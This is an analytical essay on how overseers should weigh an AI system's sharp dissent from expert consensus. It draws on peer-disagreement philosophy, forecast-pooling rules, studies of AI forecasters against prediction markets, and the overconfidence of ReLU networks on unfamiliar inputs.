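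An overseer can safely reject a dissent that breaks a constraint everyone accepts, for example by giving a probability above 1. The same check can also show that the accepted answer is wrong. In the physics question about the four stars, the official answer was negative where no negative answer was possible, and the model contradicted it. Most sharp dissents, however, break no such constraint and are just far from what anyone expected. An expert's sense that such an answer is ridiculous may be closer to intuition than to a step-by-step check.

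### Careful Checking

In a harder case, neither answer is absurd. The diner works out his share on paper, checks it, and repeats the calculation several ways on a reliable calculator, always getting $43. His friend, who appears to have been just as careful, says $45. Christensen calls this case Careful Checking and bases it on examples by Jennifer Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances. Many people feel that the diner should hardly lower his confidence in $43, and should suspect that something is wrong with his friend. Sosa concludes that the diner's only reason to stop treating her as a peer is the disagreement itself, which would make Independence false.

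In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) argues that the force of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence someone had beforehand and on what they know about their own situation, which she calls *personal information*. Her examples, quoted in Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence*, include knowing that one is not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing the same about the other person.

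Christensen accepts that the diner may stand firm, but argues that he can do so without breaking Independence. Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose each person slips in 1% of mental sums. Suppose also that one time in 10,000 a friend is joking, drunk or only pretending to do the sum, and that the diner can rule this out for himself but not for her. If they disagree after mental arithmetic, the chance that the fault is hers is

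(0.01 + 0.0001)/(0.02 + 0.0001)

or just over 50%. Now suppose careful checking reduces ordinary slips to one in a million for each of them. The chance becomes

(0.000001 + 0.0001)/(0.000002 + 0.0001)

or 99%. Once ordinary slips are nearly impossible, the strange explanations dominate, and the diner can exclude those only on his own side. The figure of $43 appears nowhere in this reasoning. He could have gone through it before the bill arrived, so he isn't using his answer to discredit hers.

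Besong thinks Lackey's view, on its most natural reading, allows too much stubbornness. In his example, Keith sees a man he recognises as his student Tom steal a library book. He calls out Tom's name and the thief runs. His colleague Terence tells him that Tom had said he would be thousands of miles away that day, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith had good reason to be confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. He should still become less sure, because Terence has given him relevant information. An AI dissent can also provide relevant information. When the German screening software flagged the 69-year-old woman's mammogram, it also marked a specific area for the conference to examine. The conference would have had no good reason to skip that examination just because it was confident in the original readings, however confident it was.

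Machuca, in *Disagreement*, doubts that personal information can often break the tie in real disputes, because people have limited or inaccurate information about their own and other people's reliability.

Elga covers all these cases with one rule. On learning of a disagreement, a person's probability of being right should equal the probability they would have given beforehand, supposing that a disagreement of this kind arose:

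*P*(right, now) = *P*(right, beforehand | *D*)

Here *D* stands for the circumstances of the disagreement, such as how hard the sum was, how much coffee each person had drunk, how sure each felt and how absurd each found the other's answer. It excludes the detailed reasoning behind either answer, because assessing that would mean working through the disputed question again.

Elga applies the rule to a bill where one person's answer is $28 and the other's is $280. Before doing the sum, the first person would probably have said, "If we disagree and I find her answer insane, I'm much more likely to be right." So he can favour his own answer. But if she finds his answer equally insane, and each of them had to back down about half the time in past disputes of this kind, he should think they are equally likely to be right.

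For an overseer deciding between experts and a system, the corresponding number is the system's accuracy on dissents. Elga gives no method for estimating it, and calls the assessment of advisers "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". His rule is still useful because it requires the overseer to make the estimate before considering the disputed case. A screening programme could write down in advance how often it expects its software to be right when the software gives a very high score to a mammogram that both radiologists have passed. If the programme waited until the radiologists had explained why the mammogram is clear, the reasoning in dispute would probably affect the estimate.

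### One against 192

In most of these examples one person disagrees with another, whereas an AI that sharply dissents disagrees with a group. *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors* (Frances, 2012) describes a closer case. Two hundred people add up a list of two-digit numbers in a minute, and 192 of them get 540. One of the other eight, who is far better at arithmetic than everybody else, gets 530 and sticks to it after hearing the others' answers. Frances argues that someone who got 540 can reasonably keep believing it while admitting that the dissenter is the better mathematician, because one excellent adder is more likely to slip than 96% of the group are to make the same slip on an easy sum.

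The argument depends on the 192 not sharing a source of error. Many people get certain well-known trick sums wrong in the same way. For example, people who add 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10 in their heads often get 5,000, when the total is 4,100. If the list contained a similar trap, 192 matching answers would be unsurprising, and the one person good enough to avoid the trap would be the one to believe. The totals 540 and 530 differ by ten, which looks like a carrying mistake, but either side could have made it.

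An overseer who sides with the consensus because many experts share it needs some reason to think that they reached their answers separately and in different ways.

### Personal information about a machine

The experts on a panel can usually vouch for their own sobriety and sincerity, but a whole panel is seldom wrong because its members are drunk or joking. A shared blind spot is a likelier cause, and they can't detect it by introspection. Christensen also illustrates this problem, by imagining that he takes part in trials of a drug that ruins people's algebra while leaving them feeling clear-headed. In recordings of earlier sessions, he sees himself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. If he has just swallowed a pill with a 50% chance of being the drug, he should doubt his algebra however clear it seems.

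Suppose the experts take the diner's place in the calculation for Careful Checking, and the system takes the friend's. The calculation gives a 99% probability that the experts are right because it assumes that the system has a one-in-10,000 chance of a strange failure and the experts have none. If the experts also have a one-in-10,000 chance of sharing a blind spot, the probability falls back to 50%, and their reports that they feel sure can't restore it.

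An overseer can often learn more about whether an AI system is working properly than about whether a friend is thinking clearly. Logs can show which file the system received, whether the scan was complete and whether the supplier changed the software last week. If the system read another patient's file, the overseer has reason to discount its answer, whatever it was, just as they would discount the judgment of a friend who had been drinking. If the overseer looks for such faults and finds none, the dissent becomes more credible because some possible errors have been ruled out. Running the system again rules out fewer errors. A repeated answer makes a random fluctuation less likely, but a consistent flaw would also produce the same answer again.

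The experts may also know something the system doesn't, in which case Independence seems too strict. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, imagines a tenant who keeps receiving letters for Adams, the previous occupant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, sees the letters and reasonably believes that Adams lives there. The tenant knows that only he and a roommate live there. Lord thinks it would be bizarre to let the tenant say that he has more evidence than Priscilla but forbid him to say what it is. He concludes that Independence is false as a general principle. He finds weaker versions, limited to people with the same evidence, more plausible as starting points, though he doubts those too.

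If hydrologists know that a pump was running near the borehole and the AI's survey data don't show it, the pump is a reason to discount the AI's answer, though they needn't discard it. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that somebody has been secretly seeding the clouds. The person who did the seeding should ask what the forecaster would say if she knew, rather than adopt the 5%. Answering that question usually takes some guesswork, but with many AI systems the overseer can add the missing fact and run the case again.

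### Replacing one's own judgement

A system with a much better record than its user is more like an authority than a peer. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should *preempt* a person's own reasons, which means replacing them instead of being weighed alongside them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work, as *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis this way doesn't adjust it to account for his own hunch.

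The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which is strong. Suppose an authority is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a layperson is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 32% of all questions, made up of 28.5% where the authority is right and 3.5% where the layperson is right. If the layperson always defers, he scores 95%. If he follows his own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he scores 82.5%. Any policy of sometimes following his own judgement will lower his accuracy unless he can pick out the cases where the authority is weak.

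That exception matters for sharp dissents, because an overseer can recognise one as soon as it appears. If a system is usually right but does badly on sharp dissents, the track-record argument supports following it only on other cases. The experiments on overrides address whether people can pick such cases well. Unlike Zagzebski's patient, an overseer also faces two authorities, because the experts have a good record too. A rule for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict doesn't settle whose verdict to take when the two conflict.

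Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for preemption by AI systems and then rejects it. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered everything they know. Systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user of trouble. And a doctor who swaps her own reasoning for an unexplained output is left with no reasoning at all. On Lange's *total evidence* view, the output is a weighty reason that the user adds to others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference on any of four grounds:

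- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A sharp dissent is a good reason to check whether the question lies outside the validated domain, but it doesn't show this by itself. It also isn't evidence of recurring errors, because it is a single output, and counting it as an error assumes that the experts are right. Nor does a wide gap show whether the experts have evidence that the system lacked, since that depends on what went into the system.

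Another ground for not deferring to an authority is that a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. A sharp dissent conflicts with the expert consensus by definition, so this ground applies whenever the experts are about as reliable as the system. It also applies to mild disagreements. An overseer who applied it strictly would defer to the system only when no comparable expert objected, and those are the cases where there is least to decide.

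Much therefore depends on what "comparably reliable" means, and Lange sets no threshold. In the invented table of 1,000 questions, the two overall scores look comparable, yet the AI was right more than three times as often as the experts when they disagreed. An overseer who compared only the overall scores would not defer to the AI in any of those disagreements, though refusing to defer might be right only in the sharpest ones.

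Lange's rule also doesn't quite fit his theory. The theory treats the output as one reason to weigh among others, but under the rule the user either defers or doesn't, which is close to preemption with a list of exceptions. The rule specifies when an overseer should stop following the system, but not how much weight to still give its answer.

### A second opinion that can't argue back

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether an AI system could supply the second opinion on a diagnosis. They treat two doctors who disagree as peers. The doctor in charge can't dismiss her colleague's view without justification, and the two settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A diagnostic system may be as accurate as the colleague, but Kempt and Nagel argue that it can't exchange reasons. The doctor in charge then has to accept a diagnosis she can't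 confirm or reject it without being able to explain properly why, and she is responsible in both cases.

One proposal is a *rule of disagreement*. The doctor need do nothing more if the system confirms their diagnosis, but should seek a second human opinion if it deviates too far. This saves labour, directs human attention to large disagreements, and keeps a person answerable for the result.

Asking a second human to settle a disagreement with the system also has two weaknesses as a way of finding the truth. It misses mistakes that the first human and the system share, which account for 30 of the 910 agreements in the invented table. The second human may also repeat the first one's error. Suppose the first doctor and the system are equally likely to be right about a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a second doctor agrees with the first in 90% of the cases that the first gets right. If she also agrees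 in 10% of the cases that the first gets wrong, her agreement raises the chance that the first doctor is right from 50% to 90%. If the two trained on the same textbooks and she repeats 60% of the first doctor's mistakes, her agreement raises that chance only to 60%. When a system contradicts an established consensus, several human opinions are already in, and one more from someone with the same training will add little.

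Kempt and Nagel had in mind systems that give a recommendation without explaining how they reached it. Many current systems will write out an argument for their answer. The argument may not reflect how the system reached that answer, but a doctor can still check whether the argument is sound.

### Watches and experts

Some philosophers reject the comparison with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) denies that high predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise, and opposes scholars who infer from such accuracy that people ought to rely on the system. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a related difficulty. Philosophers of science largely accept that researchers who depend on one another's work need trust as well as reliance, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can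 be held accountable.

Eloïse Boisseau argued in 2026 against the analogy between AI and human experts. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau objects to presenting AI systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses". In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

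This debate matters for responsibility, since nobody can hold an instrument to account and someone else must answer for the decision. It matters much less for how far people should revise their beliefs. Christensen compares the diners to two people whose watches are the same make and age, and have been equally reliable so far. One watch reads 4:10 and the other 4:20. Neither owner has any reason to favour his own watch, even though no one regards a watch as a colleague. The relevant facts are how often each watch goes wrong and whether either shows signs of having gone wrong this time. An overseer needs the same facts about a system and a panel of experts.

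Acting on a dissent doesn't require believing it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority, and people can rely on software in the same way. The German conference could recall a woman whom only the software had flagged, even if its members thought she was probably healthy.

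## How have lone extreme forecasts fared against the crowd?

Forecasting offers better evidence on lone dissents than most fields because forecasts can be checked against what happened rather than against expert opinion. Forecasters also have several rules for combining opinions, and the choice of rule largely determines how much weight an outlier gets.

Suppose nine forecasters give an event a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 90%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tenth forecaster is almost certain.

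| Pooling rule | Tenth says 90% | Tenth says 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 5% | 5% |
| Average in log-odds | 8.1% | 22% |
| Average in log-odds, extremized | 1.5% | 10% |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds rule averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. An outlier at 90% has less influence under this rule than under the mean, but one at 99.9999% has more, because log-odds grow without limit as a forecast approaches certainty. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds and overrides all the others. Under the mean, one forecaster among ten can move the result by at most ten percentage points.

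The median and the trimmed mean ignore a lone extreme forecast, whether or not it is right. This makes sense if most outliers are noise, which depends on who is forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the median with the mean using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In a survey of the general public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112. Ignoring extreme forecasts therefore improved the public's forecast considerably but barely changed the superforecasters'.

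*Extremizing* pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence that makes an event 70% likely, someone with all ten pieces would be much surer than 70%, so an average understates what the group knows. The usual rule multiplies the average log-odds by a number *d* greater than 1:

log-odds of the pool = *d* × average log-odds

Alur and colleagues use *d* = √3, which improved the score of their AI forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1085. But extremizing moves the pooled forecast further from a correct minority, as the fall from 8.1% to 1.5% shows, unless the pooled forecast is already on the minority's side of 50%. For example, if nine forecasters say 40% and one says 99%, averaging their log-odds gives 52%, and extremizing raises it to 54%.

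Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a method that can find the right answer when only a minority gives it. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 25% will say no, while 35% say no and predict that 20% will. The average prediction is that 23% will say no, but 35% actually do, so "no" is *surprisingly popular* and the method picks it. In tests, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

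The "surprisingly popular" method works when the minority knows something and also knows that most people don't. It doesn't favor a familiar eccentric belief, because everyone already expects a few people to hold it. It also needs a fair number of voters. If an AI is the only dissenter on a panel of ten and the others expected unanimity, the method will select the AI's answer, whatever it is, because it got more votes than predicted. An overseer could still use part of the idea by asking the AI to predict what the experts will answer and why. If it predicts both correctly and still disagrees, it probably isn't disagreeing just because it missed the standard view.

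### Ten experts worth two

A majority of nine to one is weaker evidence if the nine make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* experts has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the experts' average is then *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

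*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between experts' errors is *r* = 0.5, ten experts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 2. Frances's 192 people who agree on a sum would also count as just under two if their errors were this closely correlated.

An AI's dissent deserves more weight when the experts' errors are correlated. If an AI is as accurate as one expert and its errors are unrelated to theirs, it should get 1/11, or 9%, of the weight against ten independent experts. Against ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, it should get 1/2.8, or 35%. But the formula uses a single correlation for all cases. Experts who err independently on routine questions may still share a blind spot on an unusual one, and if errors are heavy-tailed, that blind spot would be hard to detect from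 routine cases.

### Those who called the extreme event

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a crash nobody else saw coming may be a sign of poor judgement, even though people naturally admire it. They reason that because extreme outcomes are rare, forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to a signal predict them more often.

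An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an outcome follows a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters each see a signal, which is the outcome plus noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. Under precision weighting, they should halve the signal. The careful forecaster does so, but the over-reactor reports it unchanged. Any value above 2 counts as extreme, and the outcome exceeds 2 only 2.3% of the time.

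| | Careful forecaster | Over-reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Forecasts above 2 | 0.23% | 7.9% |
| Extreme outcomes correctly called | 6% | 64% |
| Extreme calls that come true | 61% | 18% |

The over-reactor correctly predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes as the other type of forecaster, but has twice the squared error overall. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just correctly predicted an extreme outcome is about 91% likely to be an over-reactor, and their next extreme prediction will probably be wrong. Anyone who judges forecasters only by the years when something extreme happened will overrate over-reactors, because even a person who predicts a recession every year will be right in every recession year.

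Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments and *Wall Street Journal* surveys of economists fit their model. In the laboratory, according to Denrell's account for Warwick Business School, the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and did not mind differing from others. The surveys cover three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts. The economist Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

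Daily Speculations, a blog hostile to the study, reports that the data run from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that a forecast or outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% from the average prediction. It gives a correlation of 0.53 between the study's measure of extreme forecasting and average error. The blog objects that three years is short, which is fair, and that people who forecast far from the average will naturally have larger errors. The second objection is weaker, because if the economists had departed from the average for good reasons, the outcomes would have tended to differ from it in the same direction, and their errors would have been smaller.

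In the invented example, though, the over-reactor sees the same evidence as the careful forecaster. An overseer who knew about the habit could halve the over-reactor's forecasts and make them as accurate as the careful forecaster's. So a dissenter with a poor record may be exaggerating real evidence, and the best response may be to move part of the way towards the dissent.

### Bold stock analysts

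Research on company earnings forecasts seems to show the opposite. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classed a stock analyst's revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contained more of the analysts' private information.

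The two results are compatible, partly because the studies looked at different kinds of forecast. Clement and Tse count a forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, no matter how small the gap. If both were $2.00 a share, a forecast of $2.03 would be bold. Their result is therefore about departures in general, not sharp dissents in particular. Denrell and Fang looked at extreme forecasts and asked how accurate the people who made them were overall.

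Clement and Tse also found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large broker. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts risked their jobs by departing from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. Such analysts have good reason to stay near the crowd unless they know something others don't. Economists quoted in the press can face the opposite incentive, because the only person to predict a recession gets the attention. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) found that the economic forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

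In the table above, 61% of the careful forecaster's extreme calls come true, compared with only 18% of the over-reactor's, though both saw the same evidence. An overseer should therefore find out how often a dissenter dissents and what they stand to lose by dissenting. An AI system has no job to lose and no reputation to build, so its boldness depends on how its developers trained and prompted it. But an overseer can still count how often it departs sharply from the experts, without knowing who was right.

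### Hurricane Sandy and the New York snowstorm

In the early 2010s, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran the global weather model with the best average record. In October 2012, about a week before Hurricane Sandy reached land, this model showed the storm turning left into the north-eastern United States, while the main American model, the GFS, showed it heading out to sea. Past storms seemed to support the GFS forecast, since hurricanes that far north usually curve away from the coast. Hall and Sobel (2013) later estimated that a hurricane would strike New Jersey at an angle as direct as Sandy's only about once in 700 years.

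Sandy came ashore near Atlantic City on 29 October. Magnusson and colleagues (2014), most of whom worked at the European Centre, compared forecasts from several weather centres in *Evaluation of Medium-Range Forecasts for Hurricane Sandy*. They found that the Centre's forecasts clearly indicated the landfall seven days ahead and were the most consistent about its location.

In January 2015 the European model forecast around two feet of snow or more for New York City, while the GFS gave lower totals. The National Weather Service forecast 20 to 30 inches and officials shut the subway, but Central Park got 9.8 inches. Another American model, the NAM, also forecast heavy snow for the city, so the European model was less isolated than it had been for Sandy, and the two cases are only roughly comparable.

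The forecast of a major storm was correct, and about two feet of snow fell on parts of Long Island. New York lay near the storm's western edge, where snowfall dropped off steeply. Greybush, Saslo and Grumm (2017) examined the forecasts for this storm and another a year later, and traced the uncertainty along that edge to errors in the position of the low-pressure centre. A modest error in the storm's position, measured in miles, therefore became a huge error in snowfall, measured in inches. For Sandy, by contrast, the models disagreed about whether the storm would come ashore at all. Before treating a dissent as extreme, an overseer should check whether the gap would still look large in another unit.

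The European model's average record was equally good before both storms, so forecasters could not have used it to decide which dissent to follow. In 2015, they could get more useful information from ensembles, which are made by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Greybush and colleagues found that the ensemble forecasts varied widely and that the actual errors justified this spread. A single forecast of two feet did not show how easily the city could get much less.

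### AI forecasters against the market

AI systems now forecast thousands of questions whose outcomes become known within weeks, so researchers can examine their dissents in bulk. On average, the systems are very good. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a gap that chance could easily explain.

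Lone extreme forecasts are usually compared with prices in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. These prices are a demanding standard. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from three markets and Metaculus, which found that forecasts were well calibrated overall, with some biases in important areas.

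Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten AI models on 150 markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. How often it was on the right side depended on how sure the market was:

| Market price | Disagreements | Claude on the right side |
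|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 68 | 80.9% |
| 10 to 20 points from 50% | 52 | 65.4% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% |

The cases in the bottom row most resemble a sharp dissent from an expert consensus, and Claude was wrong in four out of five of them. Its Brier score on those cases was 72% worse than the market's. An overseer who followed Claude whenever it strongly disagreed would have done well on open questions and badly on apparently settled ones.

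Even so, 19.8% is surprisingly high. Outcomes that a well-calibrated market gives less than a 10% chance should happen less than 10% of the time, but they happened about twice that often when Claude objected. The dissents seem to have contained real information, but Claude greatly overstated it. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance, an AI gives it 60%, and events of this kind happen 20% of the time. The market's average Brier score would be 0.18 and the AI's 0.32, but a forecast of 20% would beat both with a score of 0.16.

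This evidence is thin. The 81 cases include repeated forecasts of the same markets, so a few surprising outcomes could account for much of the result. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error. Many of the markets were also small, with a median trading volume of $35,000, and a price set by a few traders is a weak consensus. Timing also mattered, because Claude with web search beat the market just after trading opened but did much worse just before it closed, when the price reflected far more information.

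*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger collection of forecasts. For seven of the twelve models whose dissents it profiles, the share of forecasts on the right side of the market fell from over 50% to below 30% as the gap between model and market grew to 50 points. For three others, the share fell more gradually. The last two, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, were about as reliable at wide gaps as at narrow ones, and they also dissented least. Gemini 3 stayed within 15 points of the market in 94% of its forecasts, compared with 59% for DeepSeek R1. This fits the idea that rare dissents deserve more attention, though models that seldom dissent also provide few dissents to judge them by.

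Most dissents of more than 50 points were wrong, even those from the cautious models. Gu and colleagues point out that betting on them could still make money. If the market price is 10 cents, the AI's forecast is 70% and such events happen 25% of the time, a bettor who follows the AI loses three times out of four but gets back 25 cents on average for every 10 cents staked. An overseer can use the same reasoning if acting on a dissent has small downsides and ignoring a correct one has large ones.

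One of Gu and colleagues' examples is a well-founded dissent. In March 2026 traders were betting on whether the US emergency oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve had stood at 415.44 million for weeks, but the government had announced a large release, and the contract for "above" sold for 12 cents. Gemini 3 had also been betting on a fall. It then took into account that the official weekly count takes place at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first contracts only on the Friday of the latest count. It predicted that the next report would almost certainly still show more than 415 million barrels, and it was right. Anyone could have checked its reasoning before the report came out. Gu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such dissents are.

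### Does adding the AI improve the pool?

An overseer who can't tell which dissents are right might give the AI's forecast some weight on every question. Alur and colleagues estimated the best weight using 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. Their AI forecaster was less accurate than the market, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111 (lower is better). Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, gave 0.106. The best weight for the AI is uncertain, but its 95% interval, 12% to 47%, excludes zero.

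On another set of 76 market questions, the AI was more accurate than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. Their combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a tournament to predict which new ventures would succeed. Combining the best human's ranking with the best AI's brought no benefit, because the human's ranking pulled the combined one away from the AI's, which was better.

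A little algebra shows when a simple average helps. Let the better forecaster's errors have a typical size of 1 and the other's a typical size of *k*, with a correlation of *r*. The average has a squared error of (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*)/4, which is less than 1 if

*k*² + 2*rk* < 3

If two forecasters' errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts can beat using the better forecaster's alone, even when the weaker forecaster has almost three times the squared error. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the limit is 1.7 times. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates what the group already has.

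In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of many AI forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score. By the formula, an equal average of that forecast and the market's would beat the market alone only if *r* were below 0.35. That is unlikely, since a surprising outcome tends to produce large errors in both. Giving the AI forecast a smaller weight might still help. Adding more AI systems doesn't necessarily improve the forecast. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals.

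All these results are averages over many questions, most of them without a sharp dissent, so a fixed weight may be wrong for the rare question where forecasts differ widely. Alur and colleagues tested ways to handle disagreement within their own system, which makes ten forecasts of each question. Taking the mean, the median or the trimmed mean made almost no difference. When they asked another AI to read the ten forecasts and combine them, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the mean, scoring 0.117 against 0.114 (lower is better). They then had it identify what the forecasts disagreed about, search for facts that could settle the matter, and change the mean only if it was highly confident. This scored 0.1125, better than any of the simple rules.

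### When the forecasters shared one error

A broad consensus of forecasters recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

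Todd made the same mistake, though he thought his forecast was bold. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Hedging like this is reasonable for a single question, but if thousands of forecasters hedge the same way about the same trend, their errors all point in the same direction, and averaging their answers doesn't remove that error.

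Lone forecasters did better than the consensus on this occasion. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Company leaders were slightly too optimistic but closer than most. If Denrell and Fang are right, one such success is weak evidence of good judgement, and company leaders had commercial reasons to predict fast progress whatever they knew. The consensus's misses on revenue, test scores and mathematics are also weaker evidence against it than separate errors would be, because all three depended on the same underlying trend. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

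## Do systems make extreme errors on unfamiliar cases?

Forecasting records show how often dissents turn out right, but an overseer facing a single dissent also wants to know its cause. Sometimes the AI has broken down on a case unlike its training data. But unfamiliar cases often lead a system to give a moderate answer instead of an extreme one, and some dangerous dissents come from ordinary data.

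### Five causes and their traces

Most sharp dissents have one of five causes, which leave traces in different places.

| Cause | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A tumour of a kind absent from the training images | The training data contain no similar cases |
| Corrupted input | A scan cut off halfway, or a blood test in the wrong unit | The dissent disappears when someone enters clean data |
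| Misleading pattern in ordinary data | Patients with one condition did well because they got extra care | The same dissent recurs in every case with that feature |
| Information the experts lack | An old scan that only the system received | The dissent disappears without that item, and the experts move when they see it |
| Mistake by the experts | Two radiologists overlook the same shadow | New experts who don't know the earlier verdicts fail to reproduce the consensus |

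Checking the input can reveal a strange or damaged file but not a misleading pattern, because each case looks normal on its own. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many cases that share a feature. A very rare disease may also be unfamiliar to both the software and the radiologists, in which case the radiologists' consensus is as doubtful as the software's dissent.

### Confidence that grows with distance

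Neural networks pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. In a very common design, known as ReLU, it then replaces any negative result with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers whose scores differ by *s*, the leading answer gets

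confidence = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network can become more confident as an input moves further from its training data. The network applies different linear formulas to different inputs, switching formulas only when an intermediate result crosses zero. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number *α*, these crossings eventually stop. A single linear formula then applies, and the gap between the class scores grows in proportion to *α*. If the gap is 0.5*α*, confidence is 62% at *α* = 1, 88% at *α* = 4 and 99.995% at *α* = 20. Confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, under a mild condition that ordinary training nearly always satisfies.

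Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise in this way until their image classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training set. They note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Many other inputs have no such limit. For example, a blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL, so a unit mix-up can multiply the input by 18, which could produce a very confident wrong answer.

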